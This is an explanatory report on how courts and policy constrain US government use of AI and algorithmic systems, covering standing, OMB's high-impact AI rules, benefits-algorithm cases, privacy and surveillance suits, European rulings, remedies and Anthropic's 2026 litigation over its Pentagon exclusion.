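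The growers might argue that the software is likely to harm some of their members. If 500 honest members apply next year and it wrongly flags 20% of them, about 100 will face delays. But in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to let an environmental group rely on the likelihood that some of its many members would be harmed. The association would have to name a member who personally faces a substantial risk, and a judge might not consider a one-in-five chance of a delay enough.

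Secret systems are even harder to challenge, because people cannot tell whether the government has used them on their data. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, sued the National Security Agency over its monitoring of internet traffic. It argued that its more than a trillion communications a year crossed the few routes by which traffic leaves the country. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*, Judge T.S. Ellis found the claim too speculative and dismissed it in 2015. An appeals court revived the case in 2017 but ended it in 2021 because litigating it would have exposed state secrets, so no court decided whether the monitoring was lawful.

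### A program is not always an agency action

If the growers had standing, they would still need a final agency action to challenge under the APA. The main obstacle is *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990). The Bureau of Land Management was reviewing old restrictions on public land, and lifting them could open the land to mining. An environmental group challenged the whole "land withdrawal review program." The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the program was only a name for the bureau's constantly changing work, which included some 1,250 decisions. Even if the bureau was breaking the law throughout, the group could not seek "wholesale improvement" from a court. It had to challenge particular decisions that harmed its members.

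A suit against "the agency's use of AI" would very likely fail for the same reason, since the models, instructions and data may change every month. But the Court said in a footnote that a person harmed by a specific order applying a measure across the board could challenge that order. The growers should therefore wait until the agency has rejected one of their members, then challenge the memo requiring every loan officer to reject applications scoring above 70.

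Challengers cannot easily avoid the problem by suing over an agency's failure to act. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges in such cases can order an agency to take only a "discrete" action that the law requires. A judge could order an agency to publish a report that Congress had demanded by a certain date, but not to supervise its software better.

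The APA also excludes from judicial review decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had ended a program for disabled children in the Southwest to spend the money on a nationwide program. The Supreme Court unanimously held that courts could not review that choice, because Congress had given the service a lump sum without saying how to divide it. If Congress gives the farm-lending agency $50 million for "modernization," a court probably could not review the agency's choice to spend $8 million on fraud software instead of more investigators. The court could still review a rule for rejecting loans, because the lending statute would provide a standard for judging the rule.

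These limits keep judges from running agencies, and a case about a loan that was actually rejected gives the court better facts than a prediction about future rejections. But waiting can harm many people when software makes thousands of decisions before anyone wins a case, as Michigan's fraud system did.

### What the White House requires for high-impact AI

Federal policy requires agencies to examine a risky system before using it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, sets minimum precautions for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, safety, or access to credit and government services. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including fraud detection in government services, social media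 monitoring in law enforcement, and risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter or stay in the country.

The farm-loan software would be on that list if its flags were a principal basis for rejecting applications. The agency would then have to take seven precautions.

| Precaution | What it would mean for the farm-loan software |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Try it on realistic applications, even if Northgate will not reveal how it works |
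| Impact assessment | Record its purpose, data, costs and effects on people's rights, have an uninvolved employee review this, and have an official sign to accept the risk |
| Monitoring | Keep checking for problems, such as more false flags after an update |
| Training | Teach loan officers what a flag does and does not show |
| Human oversight | Make suitable staff accountable, with a fail-safe where practicable |
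| Appeals | Give rejected farmers a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
| Public feedback | Let farmers and staff comment on the system, where appropriate |

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these precautions, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." Small, temporary pilot programs are exempt, as are intelligence agencies and AI that is part of a national security system. OMB also excludes software that follows only rules written by people. Michigan's fraud system worked largely that way, so a federal agency could build a very similar system without having to take any of these precautions.

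The growers could not sue just because the agency skipped its testing. OMB writes in a footnote that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public." It is a White House instruction to agencies, and OMB enforces it. A farmer who lost a loan could still cite the missing test as evidence that the agency ignored an important problem. The memorandum also requires agencies to publish summaries of their waivers, which could help challengers find a specific decision to contest.

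### When the public never heard about the formula

A challenger can sometimes stop a system by showing that the agency adopted it without the required public comment. Disabled residents of Arkansas did this in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The state's Medicaid program pays for aides who help people at home with tasks such as bathing and eating. Nurses had used their judgment to set each person's hours of help. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave each group a set number of hours. Some people's hours fell sharply although their health had not improved. The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

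The state had published a notice about changes to the program without mentioning that a formula would replace the nurses' judgment. The Arkansas Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs would probably prove that this violated the state's administrative procedure law. It upheld a temporary order against the algorithm, and a trial judge made the ban permanent in 2018.

The Arkansas plaintiffs did not have to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate, unlike the Idaho Medicaid recipients who challenged their budget formula. The litigation also revealed errors. The Verge reported that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds of people. Public comment might have exposed the mistake earlier, but only if the state had published enough detail for someone to find it. The ruling left Arkansas free to try again with proper notice, and the state introduced a new assessment system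 in 2019.

Federal law sometimes allows a similar claim. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit held that the Transportation Security Administration should have sought public comment before making full-body scanners a main method of screening airline passengers. The agency had called this a change in its internal procedures, but the court thought that producing an image of a traveler's unclothed body affected the public too much to count as one. It let the scanners stay in use while the agency took comments. The same argument could apply if an agency began requiring travelers to take an AI lie-detector test.

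That argument would fail for the growers because the APA exempts loans and benefits from its public comment requirement, but some programs have their own comment requirements. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that the Medicare statute requires public comment on certain policies even if the APA does not. Where a federal benefit program has no such requirement, a case like *Ledgerwood* may be impossible.

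### Policy choices inside a purchase

Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger of the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that when agencies buy machine learning systems, they often make policy without noticing. Someone has to decide what a system should predict, which data it should learn from, and which mistakes matter most. If an agency made those choices in a regulation, it would normally have to explain them and might have to invite public comment. When it buys finished software, the vendor may make those choices instead.

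Northgate's software might flag every application that scores above 70. Lowering the threshold to 60 would catch 50 more frauds a year but would also flag 400 more honest farmers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much trouble the government should cause honest people to catch one fraud. A Northgate engineer may have chosen 70 because it was the default for the company's banking customers.

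A bid protest would not correct this, because neither Northgate nor Calder has much reason to object to a threshold that the agency never discussed. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to identify such choices and make them with expert advice and public participation. They also want systems designed so that users can see and question the assumptions.

Public comment can take a year or more, and the model may be out of date by then, which is a good reason not to seek comments on every new version. The agency could instead publish its goal and the error rates it will accept, then replace the model as often as it likes within those limits. Courts cannot impose this approach where the APA exempts the decision, so in many cases Congress or the agencies would have to adopt it.

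### Privacy laws and access to data

A challenger may be able to attack the sharing of data instead of the software, because an agency can't match or score records it can't get. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids a federal agency to disclose personal records without consent unless an exception applies, such as when an agency employee needs them for work. Amendments passed in 1988 add protections for people whose benefits are checked through computer matching programs. If the payroll records in Maria Lopez's case had come from a federal agency under such a program, officials would normally have had to verify the match and give her a chance to contest it before stopping her food assistance.

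A decision to give someone access to a database is also much more specific than a program. In 2025, three organizations sued to stop the Social Security Administration from giving DOGE staff access to sensitive information about millions of Americans. A trial judge restricted the access, but the Supreme Court suspended her order. On April 10, 2026, the full Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, canceled the order and sent the case back, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration* (2026).

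The appeals court accepted that the organizations had standing. They lost because they had not shown that irreparable harm was likely without an early order, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). The court considered only the evidence that the trial judge had when she issued the order. Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026) reports that the government conceded in January 2026 that DOGE associates might have accessed data improperly. That admission came too late for the court to consider, but the organizations can use it as the case continues.

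Other privacy cases have survived without producing a quick remedy. In March 2026, a Washington judge let unions pursue privacy claims in a case about Labor Department records, according to MLex's *Unions' case over US DOGE data access survives; authority challenge dismissed* (2026). He rejected their claim that DOGE had exceeded its authority, because they had not identified a specific statute it had violated. Mealey's *Summary Judgment Denied For Unions, Government On APA Claims* (2026) reports that neither side could win on the APA claims until the court heard more on the disputed facts. In New York, a judge refused to block a plan to share aid recipients' information with the Department of Homeland Security, again because the challengers had not shown irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

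A challenge is stronger when the agency lacks legal authority to collect the data. The Justice Department wanted states' unredacted voter information to check the rolls against immigration databases. Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned* reports that a Washington judge struck the policy down because the voting laws the department cited were meant to protect the right to vote, not take it away. On that reasoning, more accurate matching would not have saved the policy.

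### The suit over monitoring visa holders' speech

Monitoring can also violate the First Amendment if it frightens people into silence. On October 16, 2025, three unions representing auto workers, communications workers and teachers sued the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies. In their current complaint, posted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represents them, the unions allege that the government uses AI to search for disfavored views in the online posts of noncitizens lawfully in the country, and that officials publicly threaten such people with immigration enforcement (EFF (2026)).

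In their complaint, the unions trace the program to an initiative called "Catch and Revoke," according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary. A "Tiger Team" of Homeland Security analysts allegedly compiled information on people whose speech about Palestine the government disliked. Lisa Femia, one of the unions' lawyers, told The Intercept (2025) that others had challenged visa revocations, but that this was the first suit against the surveillance program itself.

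The government asked Judge Alvin Hellerstein to dismiss the case, arguing that the unions lacked standing and that immigration law barred review (Clayton and Jude, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). The unions replied that the program had chilled their members' speech (Hasan, Poirot and colleagues, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

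Hellerstein ruled for the unions on October 1, 2026, finding that they could sue both for their own injuries and on behalf of their members, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. Femia (2026) calls it the unions' first major ruling in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*. As of November 14, the docket showed no decision on whether the program works as the unions describe or whether it is unlawful.

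The alleged threats matter because fear of being watched is not enough by itself to sustain a challenge. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the Army's collection of information about civilian political activity because the plaintiffs had shown only a "subjective" chill. A graduate student who deletes a post because officials have threatened to revoke visas over such posts has a more concrete complaint.

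Courts have ruled both for and against the government in similar cases. In June 2025, Judge J. Michelle Childs dismissed a suit over social media checks on student visa applicants for lack of standing (Knox, 2025, *Judge Dismisses Student Visa Social Media Vetting Case*). In July 2026, Chief Judge Boasberg temporarily blocked an immigration policy aimed at people whose work the government considered foreign censorship, including researchers who study social media. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which helped bring the case, reports that he concluded the policy discriminated against one set of viewpoints. The unions sent that ruling to Hellerstein six days later.

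The unions' First Amendment claim would be much the same if officials read every post themselves. AI matters mainly because it lets the government monitor far more people, which makes it more plausible that the program affects the unions' members. OMB's precautions may well apply to this kind of monitoring too, but the unions cannot enforce them.

### Two European rulings on deployment

In 2020, courts in the Netherlands and Britain reviewed government systems directly, without first requiring someone to lose a benefit or be arrested. The Dutch system, SyRI, combined data from different agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including records of work, debts, housing and education. The government did not have to tell people that the system had flagged them.

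Civil liberties groups and a trade union sued under Dutch law, which lets organizations bring cases to protect a general interest. In February the Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The government may interfere with that right only under a clear law and to the extent necessary. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law did not balance that aim fairly against the right to private life because the system was too opaque.

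The Dutch government said SyRI only compared files and did not learn from data. The judges could not check this because the government had withheld the risk model, arguing that fraudsters would adapt to it. The secrecy counted against the government. In an American standing dispute, secrecy would more often hurt the challengers, who have to show how the system affects them.

In the British case, South Wales Police used live facial recognition cameras to compare passersby's faces with a watchlist, and deleted the data almost immediately if there was no match. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected to being scanned while shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest. In August the English Court of Appeal ruled in his favor on three grounds. The police had left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference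 with private life was not "in accordance with the law." Their data protection impact assessment was inadequate. They had also breached a statutory duty to consider equality by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The manufacturer had kept details of the software's training data confidential. The court understood why, but held that the police could not delegate their equality duty to a vendor or use its secrecy as an excuse. It did not find that the software was biased. It also rejected Bridges's argument that scanning him had been disproportionate, so the police could use the technology again under better rules.

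| Duty in the European cases | What the government had to show | Closest American rule |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for private life (SyRI and Bridges) | A clear law and a justified interference | The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches but often does not cover watching people in public |
| Data protection impact assessment (Bridges) | An adequate assessment of the risks to people's rights | A 2002 law on privacy assessments, and M-25-21 |
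| Equality duty (Bridges) | Reasonable steps to check for bias | Bans on discrimination, which individuals often cannot enforce without proof of intent |

The difference between British and American law is clearest with impact assessments. American agencies must write documents much like the one that the South Wales Police got wrong. But in 2017 the D.C. Circuit held that a privacy group could not sue over a missing assessment under the 2002 law, because Congress had meant to protect individuals' privacy, not the group's interest in information. In the United States, Bridges probably could not have sued until the cameras misidentified him.

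## What can a court order, and what happens afterwards?

Ed Bridges won his case against the South Wales Police, but the force could use facial recognition again once it had written better rules. An American agency that loses in court often gets a similar chance to fix the problem and carry on. What the winner gains depends on what the judge orders, how soon the order comes, and whether the agency has another lawful way to do the same thing.

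### Suspending, canceling and sending back

Suppose the farm-lending agency's memo tells loan officers to reject every application that scores above 70, and some rejected farmers sue under the APA. They could ask for several kinds of order.

| Order | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Suspend the memo during the case | The farmers must meet a four-part test |
| Preliminary injunction | Forbid the agency to follow the memo during the case | Much the same test |
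| Vacatur | Cancel the memo after the ruling | A judge may refuse if canceling it would cause serious disruption |
| Return to the agency without vacatur | Make the agency reconsider while the memo stays in force | The agency can keep rejecting farmers in the meantime |
| Permanent injunction | Forbid the agency to do the same thing in future | The farmers must show a harm that vacatur would not fix |
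| Damages | Pay for the farmers' losses | The APA does not allow them |

Judges deciding whether to suspend a government decision during a case consider whether the challenger will probably win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, how the order would affect the government, and what the public interest requires. Losing money doesn't usually count as irreparable harm, because a court can award the money later. But the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) doesn't allow damages, so an excluded supplier's lost sales can count. In the Court of Federal Claims, the most money a losing bidder can recover is the cost of preparing its bid.

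A court that finds a decision unlawful must either cancel it or leave it in force while the agency reconsiders. Judges weigh how serious the agency's errors were against the disruption that canceling the decision would cause. In 2012, the Ninth Circuit left an environmental decision in force because canceling it would have been "economically disastrous" and might have caused blackouts.

This test can favor an agency that has depended on unlawful software for a long time. If the farm-lending agency has used Northgate's product for three years and no longer employs enough investigators to work without it, canceling the memo overnight might stop all lending just before planting season. A judge could delay the cancellation for 90 days, giving the agency time to hire investigators without letting it keep the memo indefinitely.

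### Whom the order protects

An injunction normally protects only the people who sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), trial judges had blocked President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States, and their injunctions covered everyone in the country. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave the federal courts. Justice Barrett wrote that judges may give the plaintiffs complete relief, even if it incidentally helps other people, but may go no further. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the government could keep applying an illegal policy to anyone who had not gone to court.

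If 40 of 3,000 rejected farmers sue, an injunction might help only those 40. The others could benefit if the case became a class action, which *CASA* still allows. The farmers could also ask the judge to vacate the memo, which would stop the agency from applying it to anyone.

The Court expressly left open whether the APA permits vacatur. The statute tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. Justice Gorsuch suggested in 2023 that this may only mean disregarding the action in the case at hand. Justice Kavanaugh argued in 2024 that it means canceling the action, as courts had long assumed. He pointed out that rules harm many people they don't regulate, such as a factory's neighbors, and that an order protecting only the plaintiff from enforcement would not help them. That is a good practical argument, and it applies to AI too. A neighbor who objects to an agency's approval of driverless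 trucks needs the approval canceled, since the agency is not enforcing anything against her.

Judge White's nationwide order protecting foreign students' records came about five weeks before *CASA*. A judge who wanted to protect all the students today would probably have to certify a class or vacate the policy. *CASA* mattered much less to Anthropic, because the orders Anthropic challenged all concerned one company.

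### The automatic hold on a protested contract

A losing bidder can often pause work on a contract without persuading a judge. If Calder protests Northgate's contract to GAO in time, the agency must normally suspend the work until GAO rules.

The head of the agency's contracting office can override the hold by finding in writing that going ahead is in the best interests of the United States, or that urgent and compelling circumstances won't allow the agency to wait. Calder could challenge the override in the Court of Federal Claims. In *Reilly's Wholesale Produce v. United States* (2006), that court asked what would happen if the agency waited, whether it had reasonable alternatives, how the costs compared with the benefits, and how the override would affect competition.

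Wanting better software sooner would be a weak reason for an override, especially if the previous contractor could stay for another three months. The agency would have a better case if its old fraud system had just failed and only Northgate could replace it in time. Congress also discouraged agencies from using an override to make an award irreversible. If an agency relies on the "best interests" ground and GAO later sustains the protest, GAO must recommend a remedy without regard to the cost of undoing the contract.

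An excluded supplier has no automatic hold, so it loses business from the first day unless a court intervenes.

### Anthropic's 210 days

Anthropic asked two courts for temporary relief and got it from one.

| Day | Date in 2026 | Section 3252 exclusion and February 27 orders | Section 4713 exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | February 27 | Trump and Hegseth announce their orders | |
| 5 | March 4 | Anthropic receives the formal exclusion | Anthropic receives the formal exclusion |
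| 6 | March 5 | The Pentagon tells its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days | The same instruction |
| 27 | March 26 | Judge Lin grants an injunction but delays it for a week | In force |
| 34 | April 2 | The injunction takes effect | In force |
| 40 | April 8 | Blocked | The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay |
| 181 | August 27 | Lin strikes them down | In force |
| 210 | September 25 | Struck down | The D.C. Circuit upholds it |

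Anthropic had evidence of immediate losses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) records that three contractors ended their agreements with the company, some on the government's instructions, and that three nearly completed deals worth over $180 million in total fell through. The government suggested that Anthropic could seek money in the Court of Federal Claims. Judge Lin replied that the company was challenging a ban on future business, for which that court could not compensate it.

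The government said an injunction would expose military systems to sabotage by a hostile supplier, but Lin's order did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. For the same reason, she set a bond of only $100. A plaintiff posts a bond to cover the other side's losses if an injunction turns out to be wrong, and the government had not shown that it would lose anything.

Lin delayed the injunction for a week so that the government could ask the Ninth Circuit for an emergency stay. The government appealed but never asked for the stay. In August it asked for another week's delay, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused, noting that the government had complied for more than five months without identifying any harm.

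The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, described Anthropic's injuries as mainly financial when it refused a stay on April 8. The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces the order at length. The judges thought a hearing would be valuable to Anthropic only as a way to keep profitable contracts, and they saw no sign that the company had stopped speaking out. They noted that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and that the dispute seemed to have brought in new ones. They accepted that Anthropic could not recover its losses later, but gave more weight to the burden on the military during a war. They did not say who was likely to win the case.

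What each court was asked to suspend explains part of the difference. The February 27 orders threatened Anthropic's business with every federal agency and every military contractor, while the Section 4713 exclusion covered only work for the Pentagon. Lin's injunction had also removed the larger threat six days before the D.C. Circuit ruled. But the D.C. Circuit was less convincing when it said a stay would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier. Lin had just written an order that left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and the D.C. Circuit could have done the same. Its concern about contractors building Claude into military products was more realistic.

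The government also suggested that the statute governing Section 4713 cases gives the court no power to grant a stay. The D.C. Circuit did not decide that question. If the government is right, a supplier excluded under Section 4713 has to wait for a final ruling, however strong its case. Anthropic waited 200 days from the day it sued, even though the court had agreed to expedite the case.

### A judgment with limited effect

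In August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California vacated both the Section 3252 exclusion and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. The government wanted her to send both actions back to the Pentagon but leave them in effect, as the D.C. Circuit had done with Hesai's listing. Lin distinguished *Hesai* because the appeals court had found only procedural errors there, while she found that Hegseth had no power to take these actions on the facts before him.

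The judge added a permanent injunction because vacatur would not stop agencies from carrying out Trump's order. Trump was not a defendant, so the injunction applied to the agencies instead. The government said it was not enforcing Hegseth's order to contractors but would not agree to a binding ban on enforcing it. According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), the final order still lets the Pentagon switch to another AI provider. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal.

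One week after the judgment, Under Secretary Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Pentagon and for the defense industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The Section 4713 exclusion was still in force, so the announcement did not defy Lin's ruling. Michael made the same point a week later, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

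Michael's post could still have misled contractors about how much the exclusion covered. The D.C. Circuit had noted in April that they could use Claude for customers other than the Pentagon. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the government had also conceded that the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using an ordinary licensed copy of Claude to write software for a national security system. A cautious company that read only the post might have stopped using Claude altogether.

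Agencies outside the Pentagon responded to the March injunction almost at once. The GSA restored Anthropic's products on April 3, the day after the injunction took effect. In September, Anthropic extended its GSA offer of Claude at $1 per user to October 31, according to Will (2026), *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*.

The Pentagon kept removing Claude throughout the litigation. In July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by September 1, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), which cites a memo obtained by Breaking Defense. By September 10, Michael said, about 90% of classified work had moved to other suppliers. Michael had an obvious reason to praise the replacements, and Vincent quotes him as saying that users of Palantir's Maven intelligence system liked newer versions of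 ChatGPT much better than Claude.

The Section 3252 exclusion was therefore in force for only 29 days, while the Section 4713 exclusion had lasted 205 days when the D.C. Circuit upheld it. Lin's ruling still protected Anthropic's civilian government business and its contractors' unrelated work. But even if Anthropic eventually overturns the Section 4713 exclusion and becomes eligible again, the Pentagon will have spent months building its systems around rival models, and a court can't make it switch back.

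### Xiaomi's quick removal

Xiaomi did better because its injunction came in March 2021, days before Americans would have had to stop buying its shares. In May, the Pentagon agreed to a final order canceling the listing rather than trying to defend it with better evidence. In June, President Biden replaced the investment ban with one run mainly by the Treasury Department, and Xiaomi was not on the new list. The Pentagon also left the company off the 1260H list it published in January 2025.

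The injunction may not fully explain the outcome. President Trump's administration had listed Xiaomi in its last week, and President Biden's officials had less reason to defend the decision. But without the injunction, investors might have sold their shares before the new administration finished reviewing the policy.

### Repairs in Michigan and Idaho

Michigan took much longer to repair the harm from its automated fraud findings. The state stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, and by 2017 it had agreed to refund about $21 million. That year, lawmakers reduced the penalties and barred the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer had detected a discrepancy. An employee now has to examine the facts and decide independently whether the person meant to deceive the state.

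*Bauserman* settled for $20 million in 2022, about seven years after the case began. The settlement covered only some of the 40,000 people whom the University of Michigan's Ford School counted as wrongly accused, but divided among all of them it would come to $500 each before legal fees. That would do little for someone who had gone bankrupt while the state was taking her wages. The change in the law probably mattered more, because it protects people who will never bring a case.

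Idaho's experience shows how hard it can be to replace a bad tool. After Judge Winmill ruled against the state's budget formula in 2016, Idaho agreed in a settlement to develop a new method with advice from the people it would affect. In 2023 the two sides were back in court over whether participants could see the manual for the replacement test. Winmill could stop Idaho from relying on a formula that didn't work, but he could not supply the data and testing needed for a good one.

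Xiaomi needed only to have its name removed from a list, but Idaho's participants needed the state to build something, so their victory depended much more on the state's competence and goodwill. Someone challenging a benefits system should therefore ask for both a promise of better software and interim protection, such as keeping everyone's budget at its old level.

### Trying again with a better record

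An agency that loses in court can sometimes make the same decision again, explain it better and win. The best-known example is *SEC v. Chenery*. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganization. In 1943 the Supreme Court rejected the decision because the commission had relied on court rulings that did not support that result. The commission then reached the same result based on its own experience with such reorganizations, and in 1947 the Court upheld it. Justice Jackson complained in dissent that the new explanation was no better.

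In a 2020 case about ending protection from deportation for people brought to the country as children, the Supreme Court explained what an agency may do after a court sends a decision back to it. The agency can explain its original reasons more fully, or it can follow the required procedures again and make a new decision with new reasons. It cannot add new reasons to the old decision.

An agency may not have time to justify its decision again after a court rejects its first explanation. When the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census in June 2019, the department could have offered a better one. But it had to print the forms, and the government dropped the question within weeks. An AI contract may have a similar deadline if the model will be out of date before the agency can finish a new evaluation.

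Whether the agency could exclude Northgate again depends on what it did wrong. If it skipped a hearing, it can hold one. If it said a foreign fund owned a third of Northgate when the real figure was 0.001%, it needs different evidence. If no statute covers its concern, it can't exclude Northgate unless Congress passes one. If a court found retaliation, excluding Northgate again would also be hard, because the agency would have to show that it would have excluded the company even if the company had kept quiet.

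The Pentagon would struggle to renew the Section 3252 exclusion on the same facts, since Lin held that an open refusal to change a contract is not subversion. But it has other ways to avoid Claude. Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief opposing the exclusion, argued before the first ruling in *The Right Remedy in the Anthropic Case* (2026) that judges should still leave the government free, as a customer, to end contracts, decline to renew them, or tell a contractor on a particular project not to use Anthropic. He also thought the government could seek to debar Anthropic under the proper procedures, although it would need grounds.

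These alternatives can get the Pentagon much the same result with less damage to the supplier. If an official bars Claude from one missile project, the contractor can still use it elsewhere. A supplier that loses a contract this way also avoids being officially labeled a danger to national security.

The D.C. Circuit made it easier for an agency to fix procedural errors during a lawsuit. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had wrongly claimed urgency to avoid giving it advance notice. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that any such error was harmless because the company had since answered the Pentagon's evidence in "a failed challenge" and could no longer show that the delay had hurt its case.

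That reasoning gives agencies an incentive to exclude a supplier first and hear its objections later, as long as they finish before the court rules. In *Hesai*, by contrast, the court would not assume that an earlier hearing would have been useless. One difference is that Hesai still had not received a proper hearing when the court ruled.

Courts can make an agency's second decision more meaningful by checking who reconsidered the evidence and whether anyone investigated the original mistake. Suppose a judge cancels Northgate's exclusion because the farm-lending agency never considered running the software on a closed network. If the same official signs a new exclusion two days later, adding only a sentence that says a closed network would not work, the first ruling has achieved very little. If an engineer instead spends a month testing the software on a closed network, the agency may find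 that it can keep using it safely. It may also find that borrowers' records still leak and exclude Northgate again, but Northgate would then know what it had to fix.
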